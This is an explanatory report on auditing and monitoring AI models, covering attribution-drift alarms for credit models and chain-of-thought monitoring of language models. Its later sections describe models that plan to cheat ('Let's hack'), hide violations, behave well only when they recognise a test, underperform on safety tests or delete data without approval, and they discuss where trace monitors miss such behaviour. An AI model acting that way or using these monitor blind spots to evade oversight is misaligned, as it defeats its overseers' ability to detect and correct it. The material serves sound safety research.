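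The researchers tested whether another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could predict the results of such experiments. It read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult one of three tools for interpreting activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from OpenAI and Google.

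Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that is not in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the auditor needs to know that it is the cause. The tools mostly reported both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

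The test is itself biased, because it includes only behaviours that someone can explain by editing a prompt, and anyone who can edit the prompt does not need the tool. Tools might still help with causes that no edit reveals. Supporters also argue that these tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. But when Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples of tools suggesting hypotheses, Opus could produce each hypothesis from a description of the behaviour. In one example, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

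### Findings in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, discuss the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. In both, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for things the model had not put into words, such as awareness that it was being tested, reasoning about how a grader would score it, or negative emotions. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic hedged most of the examples because no known answers exist to check them against.

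The hedging is appropriate, but developers have good reason to check why a model behaves well. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would pass a behavioural audit. A model can also pass because it fails to notice something. In the tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), several models got a perfect score of 0 in a scenario that gave them a chance to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. The transcripts showed that they never considered copying themselves because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. If a developer published only the score, readers could mistake this inattention for restraint.

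A developer can check part of a claim about unspoken awareness of testing by suppressing the features labelled as that awareness, rerunning the same scenarios and seeing whether the model behaves worse. The developer also has to suppress other features of similar strength, since any disturbance might make a model behave worse. If only suppressing the labelled features has an effect, they influence the behaviour. The label could still be wrong, because the features might represent something broader, such as fiction or unlikely events.

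### Measuring what an explanation adds

Auditing games provide a way to judge explanations without defining a perfect one. An explanation is useful in an audit if auditors who have it make more correct findings than equally capable auditors who don't, without making too many false ones. The test has to include models with no hidden objective, and both groups need the same time and access. A third group should receive explanations taken from a different model. If this group improves as much as the first, the benefit came from having more ideas to try, not from information about the audited model.

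False findings matter more when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose, in an invented test, that a tool helps auditors catch more guilty models but also makes them suspicious of innocent ones, and that 1 in 20 real models has a hidden objective:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty models that the auditor flags | 40% | 70% |
| Innocent models that the auditor flags | 10% | 60% |
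| Chance that a flagged model is guilty | 17% | 6% |

Under AuditBench's rule, this tool would count as a great success. But a developer would find that 94 percent of the models it flagged had no hidden objective, and might soon stop investigating. The report should keep the two error rates separate, because the right balance depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A 60 percent false-alarm rate may be tolerable if the next step is an hour of further questions, but not if it is cancelling a release.

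How faithful an explanation must be also depends on how the auditor uses it. The agent that saw features about AI governance used them as a lead and then got its evidence from the model's answers. An auditor can accept leads that are wrong quite often if they are easy to check. In the system cards, by contrast, the activations may be the only evidence that a model recognised a test. An explanation used as the only evidence needs its own test of faithfulness, even if the method that produced it did well in a game with planted behaviours.

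## Monitoring a deployed model by its feature attributions

An audit examines a model at one moment, so the operator has to notice any later changes. The operator can compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, but the outcomes may arrive too late. The credit card models in the FinRegLab study predicted defaults within 24 months, so a lender using one would need two years to fully check a single month's decisions. The lender would never learn whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted.

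Until outcomes arrive, the operator can watch only the inputs, the predictions and whatever it can calculate from them. Alarms based on inputs are often set off by changes that don't matter. If a lender records each applicant's browser but its model ignores this, a new browser changes the inputs without affecting any decision. Alarms based on predictions can miss changes that cancel out. If applicants' incomes and debts both fall, the average risk score may stay the same even though the model now approves people for different reasons.

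Attributions should avoid both problems. The browser's Shapley value is always zero, and the attributions for income and debt both change even if their sum does not. Several companies and researchers have therefore built alarms for attribution drift.

### The SageMaker alarm

The operator computes attributions on a baseline sample, usually from the training data, and combines them into one number per feature. It does the same for each window of production data, such as a week's applications. It then compares these numbers with the baseline and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount.

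Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, offers this procedure in a tool called SageMaker Clarify. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the tool compares the order of the features, using a measure that engineers also apply to search results, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the production ranking, and a(f) is that feature's attribution in the baseline. The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5. The ideal value, iDCG, is the same sum with the features in their baseline order. NDCG is therefore 1 if the order has not changed, and Clarify raises an alarm if NDCG falls below 0.90.

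Suppose the baseline attributions are a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2. The ideal value is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.789, and the six possible production rankings give these results:

| Production ranking | DCG | NDCG | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.789 | 1 | No |
| a, c, b | 0.776 | 0.98 | No |
| b, a, c | 0.715 | 0.91 | No |
| b, c, a | 0.676 | 0.86 | Yes |
| c, a, b | 0.665 | 0.84 | Yes |
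| c, b, a | 0.639 | 0.81 | Yes |

Ignoring a swap between the two weakest features is reasonable, but the third row also triggers no alarm, even though b has replaced a as the model's most important feature. In a credit model, that swap could change the first reason listed on many refusal notices.

Only the order of the production attributions affects the result. If they flatten to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, feature a has lost almost a third of its influence, but NDCG is still 1 and the monitor doesn't detect the change. If a smaller shift then takes them to 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, the order reverses, NDCG drops to 0.81 and the alarm goes off.

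For some models, the alarm can never go off. If the baseline attributions are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, for example, even a complete reversal of the feature ranking gives an NDCG of 0.97, which is too high to trigger it. Before relying on the alarm, an operator should calculate this lowest possible value by reversing the baseline order.

Clarify also publishes the overall SHAP value of each feature, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*. An operator could set an alarm on each value, which would catch the flattening. AWS's documentation of the 0.90 level gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for it, so users have to measure both on their own data.

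### Comparing whole distributions

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) compare the attributions of individual cases instead of one ranking. They compute SHAP values for held-out data from the training period and for new data, then train a second model, the detector, to predict which period each case's values came from. An AUC of about 0.5 on unseen cases means the detector does no better than chance, so the attributions have not noticeably changed. A higher AUC indicates explanation shift, their term for a change in the distribution of attributions.

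They tested the method on simulated data and on American census records. In one simulation, two features became correlated while each feature's distribution stayed the same. In one of the census tests, they trained income models on data about white people and gradually added Black people to the new data, without giving the models anyone's race. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's reading and the size of the change. The census column is for an XGBoost model.

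| What the monitor compares | Simulated correlation | Unseen group in census data |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Attribution ranking, with NDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, with a detector | 0.18 | 0.95 |

NDCG did worse than the detector in both tests. On four census tasks, NDCG often levelled off once the unseen group made up 20 to 40 percent of the new data, because adding more people from that group no longer changed the order of the features.

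The results are less favourable to attributions in general. The simplest input monitor did just as well on the census data, and comparing predictions, which requires no explanation tool, came close in both tests. The input detector's low score in the simulation may also be partly due to its design. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the attribution detector. If they also used it for the inputs, it could hardly have detected a changed correlation between two features, though a more flexible detector might have.

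Attributions had a clearer advantage in showing where a model's behaviour had changed. Mougan and colleagues trained models on Californian data from 2014 and applied them to 2018 data from other places. In Puerto Rico, place of birth contributed most to the shift in the model that predicted income, while citizenship contributed most in the model that predicted employment. An input monitor would have shown how Puerto Rico's population differs from California's, but not which differences affected each model.

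A correlation of 0.99 means that the reading rises steadily with the shift, but neither it nor the other figures are detection rates. An operator also needs to know which reading should trigger an alarm and how often that alarm would be false. These answers will not transfer easily between systems, since the AUC for the same unseen group ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 depending on the types of model and detector.

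### When the link between inputs and outcomes changes

Suppose a recession doubles the default rate among people who have recently changed jobs. The applicants look the same as before, and the lender still uses the same model, so it now underestimates the risk of those who recently changed jobs. Attributions depend only on the model, the inputs and the reference profile, so they don't change, and no attribution monitor can detect the error.

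Researchers call this concept shift. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect it and so can't predict a fall in accuracy. A more faithful explanation tool would not help. The problem is that the model still treats a recent job change as it did before the recession, and a perfectly faithful attribution would show that this treatment hasn't changed.

Attributions become useful again when outcomes arrive. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) treats this as a separate, second stage of monitoring. The lender can train a new model on recent outcomes and compare its attributions with the old model's for the same applicants. In a simulation with two features, the outcome changed from X₁²·X₂ to X₁·X₂². The inputs, outcomes and predictions had the same distributions as before, but the attributions of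 the two models differed. Such a comparison can help a lender understand what has changed, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. For an earlier warning, the lender could watch for signs of trouble such as missed first payments.

### Whether the alarm comes before the damage

Most studies of attribution drift test whether attributions change, not whether they change before the model fails. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) measures how long before a failure the attributions change. The models in the study classify networks, such as transactions between accounts, and each explanation marks the links that influenced the model's output.

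Szandala and Raczkowski built simulated networks that a model could recognise from either of two patterns, then gradually removed the first. A model that can use the second pattern instead keeps giving correct answers for a while, but its explanations change at once. The warning time is the period between this change and the model's failure. Each model gave a set of possible labels that should contain the true one at least 90 percent of the time, and they counted the model as failing when this guarantee no longer held.

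Each simulation ran for 130 steps, and the researchers repeated each kind of change 30 times. For three of the four gradual changes, the main attribution measure gave a median of 8 to 13 steps' warning. For the fourth, its warning came 14 steps too late, though a second measure that the researchers added afterwards did give a warning. The main measure gave no advance warning of a sudden collapse, and it correctly raised no alarm after a harmless change.

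An early alarm depended on the model having a usable second pattern. Twelve of the 30 models had none, and for them the alarm typically came after the failure. An operator can test for a second pattern before deployment by deleting the first from old cases, but only if the operator can guess which pattern will disappear.

Another test changed the background of the networks but neither pattern. The guarantee failed in all 30 runs, and the main attribution measure raised no alarm in any of them. Monitors of the network's structure, a form of input monitoring, raised an alarm in nearly every run. When the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that the harmless change caused no false alarms, one of the structural monitors also gave a longer median warning of the gradual changes, 8 steps against 3.

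This suggests using attributions alongside input monitoring. The exact figures may not carry over to credit models. Unlike the explanations in this study, Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference, so they can't all stay the same if the predictions change.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

A changed attribution can come from new applicants, a retrained model, a different reference sample or noise. The operator can separate these by changing one thing at a time and recomputing the attributions:

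| Possible cause | What to recompute | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the tool | The same cases with the same model and reference, several times | The results differ by about as much as triggered the alarm |
| Chance in who applied | Windows of the same size from a period without problems | Differences this large are common |
| Changed reference sample | The new cases with the old reference | The difference disappears |
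| Retrained model | The new cases with the old model | The difference disappears |
| New inputs | The old and new cases with the old model and reference | The difference remains |

If the model and the applicants have both changed, the share of the difference that each appears to cause can depend on which one the operator switches first. When it does, the operator should report the results from both orders.

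The reference sample is easy to overlook because a tool may update it automatically. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the risk score for each percentage point of card utilisation, and the reference is the average applicant, at 30 percent. An applicant at 50 percent gets an attribution of 2. Six months later, everyone's utilisation has risen by 10 points. Her attribution is now 3 against the old reference, but still 2 if the tool has updated the reference to the new average of 40 percent. In that case the monitor shows no change even though higher utilisation has raised every applicant's risk score, so the operator should keep the reference fixed.

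Even when the inputs are the cause, the attributions show only which ones to check. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, uses changes in SHAP values to find the causes of drift, and its developers claim that this works better than looking at forecasting errors alone. But if the attribution for income has changed, applicants may be earning less, or a data supplier may have switched from annual to monthly figures, and somebody has to inspect the data to find out.

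Seasonal changes also make monitoring harder. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, includes how to tell real shifts from seasonality, batch effects and noise in its list of the field's open problems. A lender whose mix of applicants changes before every Christmas should compare December with the previous December as well as with the training data.

### Low noise without losing sensitivity

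A monitor needs stable explanations because noise in the attributions causes false alarms. *FMMO* (2026) therefore uses TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, so that it can attribute any change in the explanations to drift. It adds an input monitor and a simplified model of the whole population, because averaged attributions can hide interactions between features.

Low noise is not enough, since a tool that explains every decision identically would never detect anything. Larger windows reduce noise without changing the tool, but they delay the alarm. Take the earlier baseline of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the operator raises the alarm level from 0.90 to 0.99 to catch a swap between b and c. Suppose also that each feature's attributions vary between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other features. In a window of 100 applicants,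 b and c would swap by chance about 8 percent of the time, causing about four false alarms a year if the lender checks weekly. With 400 applicants, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent, but a lender with 100 applicants a week would need four weeks to fill each window.

Separate alarms for each feature make the problem worse. If a monitor tests 50 features daily and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect 15 false alarms in 30 days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with input-drift detectors. One common measure, the population stability index, gave frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 cases. Using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms, but often made the detectors miss real changes. The study did not test attributions, but the same arithmetic applies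 to them. Engineers who receive too many false alarms start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

### Measuring explanation quality in production

Attributions can change while remaining faithful, and they can stay the same while being wrong. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes monitoring the quality of explanations directly, through an "explainability debt score". This is the share of sampled decisions for which no available tool gives an explanation with a quality of at least 0.75, where

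quality = 0.5 · coverage + 0.3 · consistency + 0.2 · temporal stability

Coverage measures how much the top eight SHAP features account for the variation in the predictions. Consistency measures how closely the SHAP and LIME rankings agree, and temporal stability measures how similar the explanations of similar decisions are from week to week.

None of the three parts tests faithfulness by altering an input and running the model again. The consistency part may lower the score of a good explanation, because it penalises SHAP for differing from LIME, which did poorly on complex models in the FinRegLab study.

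The evidence comes from one unnamed fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day. Over a year, its score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the model's accuracy stayed the same. Pathak claims that a trend line predicted six months in advance that the score would cross the limit of 0.25, and that the score crossed it in week 52.

The published figures contradict this. The score in week 52 was 0.23, below the limit. Pathak reports a rise of 0.008 per week, but the score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in 51 weeks, which is only 0.0024 per week. At the reported rate, the score would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to the limit by week 36, but Pathak says the trend line predicted week 50.

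Pathak also attributes 78 percent of the debt to transactions above 10,000 dollars. These made up 12 percent of the volume and had a score of 0.62, so they would have contributed about 0.07 of the total of 0.23, or roughly a third. The deliberate oversampling of large transactions doesn't explain the discrepancy, because without a correction for it, these transactions alone would have contributed about 0.29, more than the whole score.

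The case study therefore provides no evidence that anyone can forecast a decline in explanation quality. Pathak also presents TRACE as a way to comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act and says that enforcement of the article begins in August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus had postponed it.

Tracking quality over time and separately for high-risk decisions is still a good idea. A lender could do this better by applying the sufficiency test for credit notices to a sample of its refusals each month. If the pass rate falls, the notices have become less complete, whether or not the attributions have drifted.

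### Criteria for an alarm

An operator should first decide how many false alarms it can investigate. If it checks weekly and can accept one a year, it can let about 2 percent of ordinary weeks trigger the alarm. It can set the threshold by replaying past weeks in which the model worked well, judging by later outcomes. Real weeks are better for this than random samples from the training data, which leave out seasonal changes and so make the monitor look less noisy than it is.

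The operator can then insert known changes into the old data, such as incomes in the wrong unit or a group of applicants new to the model, and count how many the attribution monitor detects. The operator should run the same test on monitors of inputs and predictions, set to the same false-alarm rate. If those monitors detect as many changes, attributions are worth the extra effort only if they help staff find the cause.

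An alarm's delay is best measured by the number of decisions made before it sounds, because the same wait affects more loans at a bank that makes thousands a week. The count should start when the change occurs and include decisions made while the monitoring window fills. An alarm that sounds after three weeks may still be useful if the first defaults would take a year to appear.

The operator can test whether staff can tell the cause from an alarm by giving them the alarms from these planted changes and asking which change produced each one. The remedy depends on the cause. If the data arrive in the wrong unit, the operator needs to repair the data feed. If an update was bad, the operator needs to restore the old model. If the reference sample has changed, the model may need no repair.

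The test should also include a case in which only the relationship between inputs and defaults changes. Every attribution monitor will miss this change, and recording that failure next to the detection rate should discourage staff from treating a lack of alerts as proof that the model still works.

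## Monitoring language models through their written reasoning

An attribution monitor may need hundreds of decisions before it can raise an alarm. But a language model that edits code or moves files can do serious damage in a single task, so its monitor has to judge each task as it happens, and it can use the model's reasoning trace to do so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning traces of misbehaving models often contain explicit plans, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

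### How a trace monitor works

The monitor, usually a second language model, flags suspicious cases. The operator can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it. Along with other relevant information, a monitor may see the trace, the monitored model's actions (the commands it runs and its final answer), or both. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's monitors see both whenever Astra, its most capable broadly released model, uses tools.

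A model's written reasoning matters most when its action is ambiguous. If a model deletes a database, the command is enough to raise an alarm. But if it does badly on a safety test, its answers alone can't show whether it did so on purpose.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's reasoning trace to contain useful information. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it, so any long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. The second is propensity, meaning that models often think aloud even when they don't need to.

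Training also helps monitoring. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for their final answers, so a trace can contain intentions that training would have penalised in an answer. This depends on developers not training on the trace. Anthropic (2025) stated in a December update to its Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

A model that needs to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task will put some of that reasoning in the text, but it may still leave out the incriminating part. Some harmful actions also take little reasoning.

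### Four properties and four levels of access

People often assume that a model is easier to monitor if they can read its reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that this assumption mixes up four properties:

| Property | Question | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer read some form of the reasoning? | The trace is available |
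| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation that produced the output? | The activations encode the stated step, and this encoding contributes to the output |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can anyone isolate a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Altering that part changes the behaviour predictably |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the target behaviour? | The monitor beats a baseline on new cases |

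Mechanistic faithfulness is the strict kind that Shanklin and colleagues left out of their framework for attributions and rationales.

The evidence also depends on how close the observer gets to the computation. Li and colleagues distinguish four access tiers:

- Tier I: activations and other internal values
- Tier II: the raw trace
- Tier III: a summary or filtered version that the provider releases instead
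- Tier IV: the explanation shown to users.

A summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A monitor that works on raw traces may therefore fail on summaries. Li and colleagues tested only the first two tiers, but outsiders often lack access to the second. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception before its release. It could read Astra's traces but not those of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

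### A jury that had the answers

In their first study, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, to analyse 200 pieces of code. The model had to decide whether each contained a security flaw, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it.

They first looked for the stated reasoning inside the model using probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input. As the model reread its own earlier analyses, the probes predicted from its activations whether an analysis contained a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability. Their average AUCs for three such steps were between 0.84 and 0.98.

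Classifiers that saw only the words of the same passages did about as well, so this result may not be evidence of faithfulness. The model was processing the text at the time, so its activations would reflect the content whether or not that reasoning had led to the answer. In 170 of the 200 cases, the researchers' software had kept only the explanation that followed the trace, so the passage came from that explanation rather than the trace itself.

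Interfering with the activations is a stronger test. The probe for the step of identifying a vulnerability defines a direction, which is a pattern in the activations that accompanies that step. Li and colleagues held the model's activations along this direction at their average value while it analysed 59 pieces of code. The model's verdict changed in 15 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. The step disappeared from 13 of the 27 analyses that had originally contained it.

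The result is suggestive at best. The software could extract a verdict from both versions in only 36 of the 59 cases. The p-value was 0.051 for the changed verdicts and 0.034 for the missing step, without correction for multiple tests. One random direction changed 11 verdicts, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could judge the analyses. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury assessed the parts of each analysis by majority vote, and a fixed rule used the votes to label the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect.

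| Model that wrote the analyses | Analyses | Jury's exact accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The jury recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, it accepted DeepSeek-14B's incorrect analysis that a program would reserve too little memory for a text with a null character (the marker for the end of a text) in the middle. No such overflow can occur, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same marker.

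The jury had all the information, so its failure is not evidence that the traces were unfaithful. Another expert given the same material agreed moderately with the original human labels (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), while the jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15. A developer who responded by making the model write longer traces would be fixing the wrong part of the system.

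Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that monitors get wrong, so the jury's 42 percent is not an estimate of how well such juries usually do. A jury with models from three companies also did better when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest, scoring 71 percent against a baseline of 53, but one of its three judges gave usable votes on just 15 of the 59 cases. Noticing that a model intends to cheat is also a different task from judging a technical argument, and may take less expertise.

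### A monitor that did not need the trace

The second study used 398 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt said that a Stanford professor had endorsed a wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose that answer on 112 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint.

A monitor based on GPT-5.4 received the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the hint had influenced the model. It was right in all 22 cases, half of which were influenced. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be as low as 85 percent. A rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 right, because the model gave the hinted answer in every influenced case and the correct answer in every other case. The test therefore can't show that reading the trace helped.

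Li and colleagues also searched for the part of the model that carried the professor's influence. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the correct answer:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one. If m is 2 without the hint, −1 with it and 0.5 after the copying, then R is 0.5, meaning the copying has undone half of the hint's effect. If a part of the model carries the influence, R should be higher in influenced cases than in the others.

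None of the seven analyses isolated such a part. A search through layers and positions in the text found some promising sites, but they failed the follow-up tests. The influence may be spread widely through the model, or the methods may be too weak to find it. R is also a crude measure because the hint's original effect varied in size between cases.

About 73 percent of the selected traces mention the professor. This is some evidence of openness, but a trace can mention the professor without showing how much the endorsement influenced the answer. The researchers checked whether the traces that mentioned the professor were also the ones where copying best restored the answer. The correlation was close to zero across 30 cases and 0.58 among the nine influenced cases, which could easily be due to chance.

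### Whether a monitor needs faithful traces

Neither study established whether any trace was faithful, so neither provides an example of a faithful trace that nobody could monitor or an unfaithful one that somebody could. They do show that a researcher with evidence that a trace is faithful still has to test whether it can be monitored, and vice versa. Some researchers doubt that faithfulness is worth testing at all.

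Korbak and colleagues criticise the practice of using tests of faithfulness in place of tests of monitorability, although Li and colleagues cite them as supporting it. Their objection is that most faithfulness tests use simple questions and don't show whether a model needed to write out its reasoning or merely tended to. They ask developers to measure monitorability directly as well. The best argument for relying on faithfulness tests is that nobody can write a test for a kind of misbehaviour they haven't thought of, whereas a trace that reflects the model's real computation should help with any kind.

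*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure this faithfulness directly either, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and others argued in an earlier paper that monitorability is the property that matters for live monitoring. The two camps are close, since Emmons is also one of Korbak's co-authors.

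Emmons is right about using reasoning traces as alarms. If a trace contains the sentence "I'll skip the tests and report that they passed", that is a good warning even if the sentence played no part in the model's decision. Staff can then check the log to see whether the tests ran.

Written reasoning that shows no misbehaviour is evidence of good behaviour only if misbehaviour would have shown up in it. That depends on how completely the reasoning reflects what the model did. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that when a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't provide strong evidence of safety.

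Emmons and colleagues propose two measurements that take little effort for developers to track. Another language model scores each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer). They score only traces from correct answers to hard questions, where the model probably needed to reason in writing. Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97 percent of the maximum for legibility and 95 percent for coverage. When the researchers scrambled traces or removed steps, the scores fell as they should.

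Coverage resembles sufficiency because it measures whether the written reasoning is enough to reach the answer, not whether something else also influenced the model. A doctor who prescribes a drug because its manufacturer gave them a gift could still write a complete medical case for it.

### Measuring detection directly

A set of tests by Guan and colleagues measures whether a monitor can identify what a model did. OpenAI used the tests on Astra and describes three types. In the first, the researchers change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. In the second, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that a grader can check, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

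The score, called g-mean², is the squared geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases cleared)

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating and clears 90 percent of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work. In OpenAI's results, monitors that could read the reasoning trace did much better than monitors that could see only actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

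These tests compare monitors with and without the trace, so they avoid the main weakness of the authority study. But the tests still cover only behaviours that somebody knew how to provoke and grade.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Until this year, developers mostly reported reassuring results. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on the GPT-5.5 system card, describes the model's monitorability as mostly similar to that of past models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen substantially in Astra.

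At most trace lengths, monitors that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and monitors that saw everything generally did too. Much of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter traces and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrows when the researchers compare longer traces of the same length.

The gap doesn't close in two of the tests. One test uses health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Such traces could get the highest scores for legibility and coverage, so a developer who tracked only those scores might not notice the problem.

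Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, for several reasons that a single average would have hidden. Some of the improvement was real, because in two tests Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. In another test, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding a violation, and OpenAI did not find that Astra was any less intent on hiding it. Staff also read individual cases and traced several differences between the models to monitor errors.

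OpenAI released Astra partly because its other tests suggest that the model misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulated rerun of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misalignment 34 times and Sol 73 times. But if monitors miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, the real difference may be smaller. Missed cases probably don't explain the whole difference, because serious misalignment here includes actions such as deleting data without approval, which a monitor can often recognise without reading the model's reasoning.

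The necessity argument is also getting weaker. Even when OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, Astra can complete half the time without a trace. The estimate is rough, probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. Misbehaviour that would take a person half an hour might therefore leave nothing in the trace.

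Future designs could further reduce the need for written reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

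OpenAI says that if the decline continues, it would soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. Its shorter *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading the trace. Audits for hidden objectives are one candidate, but the tools that read activations have helped least with models trained to conceal their behaviour.

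### Training traces to be informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Monitorability Is Trainable* why trace monitoring works in some settings and fails in others. Training shapes a trace to help the model produce a good answer, but the monitor uses it for a different purpose, so information that only the monitor needs can disappear without making the answers worse. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds other causes of failure, including rewards that are badly designed and graders that are accidentally given the trace.

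Anwar and colleagues measured one such loss by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter traces. On a set of hard science questions, the model's average combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained it to write traces that make its answer easier to predict than it is from the question alone. This recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length.

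They also worked with a small coding model whose traces had almost stopped revealing when it cheated. A monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating before the extra training and 37 percent after. The false alarm rate on solutions without cheating rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The training never used the monitor's verdicts, so it did not teach the model what the monitor flags.

A monitor that misses 63 percent of cheating is still poor, and large commercial models may respond differently. But the results suggest that developers can train models to produce informative traces if they accept somewhat higher running costs.

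### A licensing statement for claims about traces

Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about reasoning traces to attach a "licensing statement" setting out which conclusions the evidence permits. In it, the writer gives the property, the cases, the access tier and the baseline. The writer then breaks the claim into links, such as from the model to its trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict, and marks each link as supported, unsupported or assumed.

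A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if it relies on an untested assumption but none of its links is unsupported, and not licensed if any link is unsupported.

Their own example applies the authority study to a university that audits a tutoring assistant. The statement justifies using the monitor to flag influenced answers within the set of cases tested. This is of limited use because the monitor had the correct answers, and a university that had them for every question could compare them directly with the assistant's.

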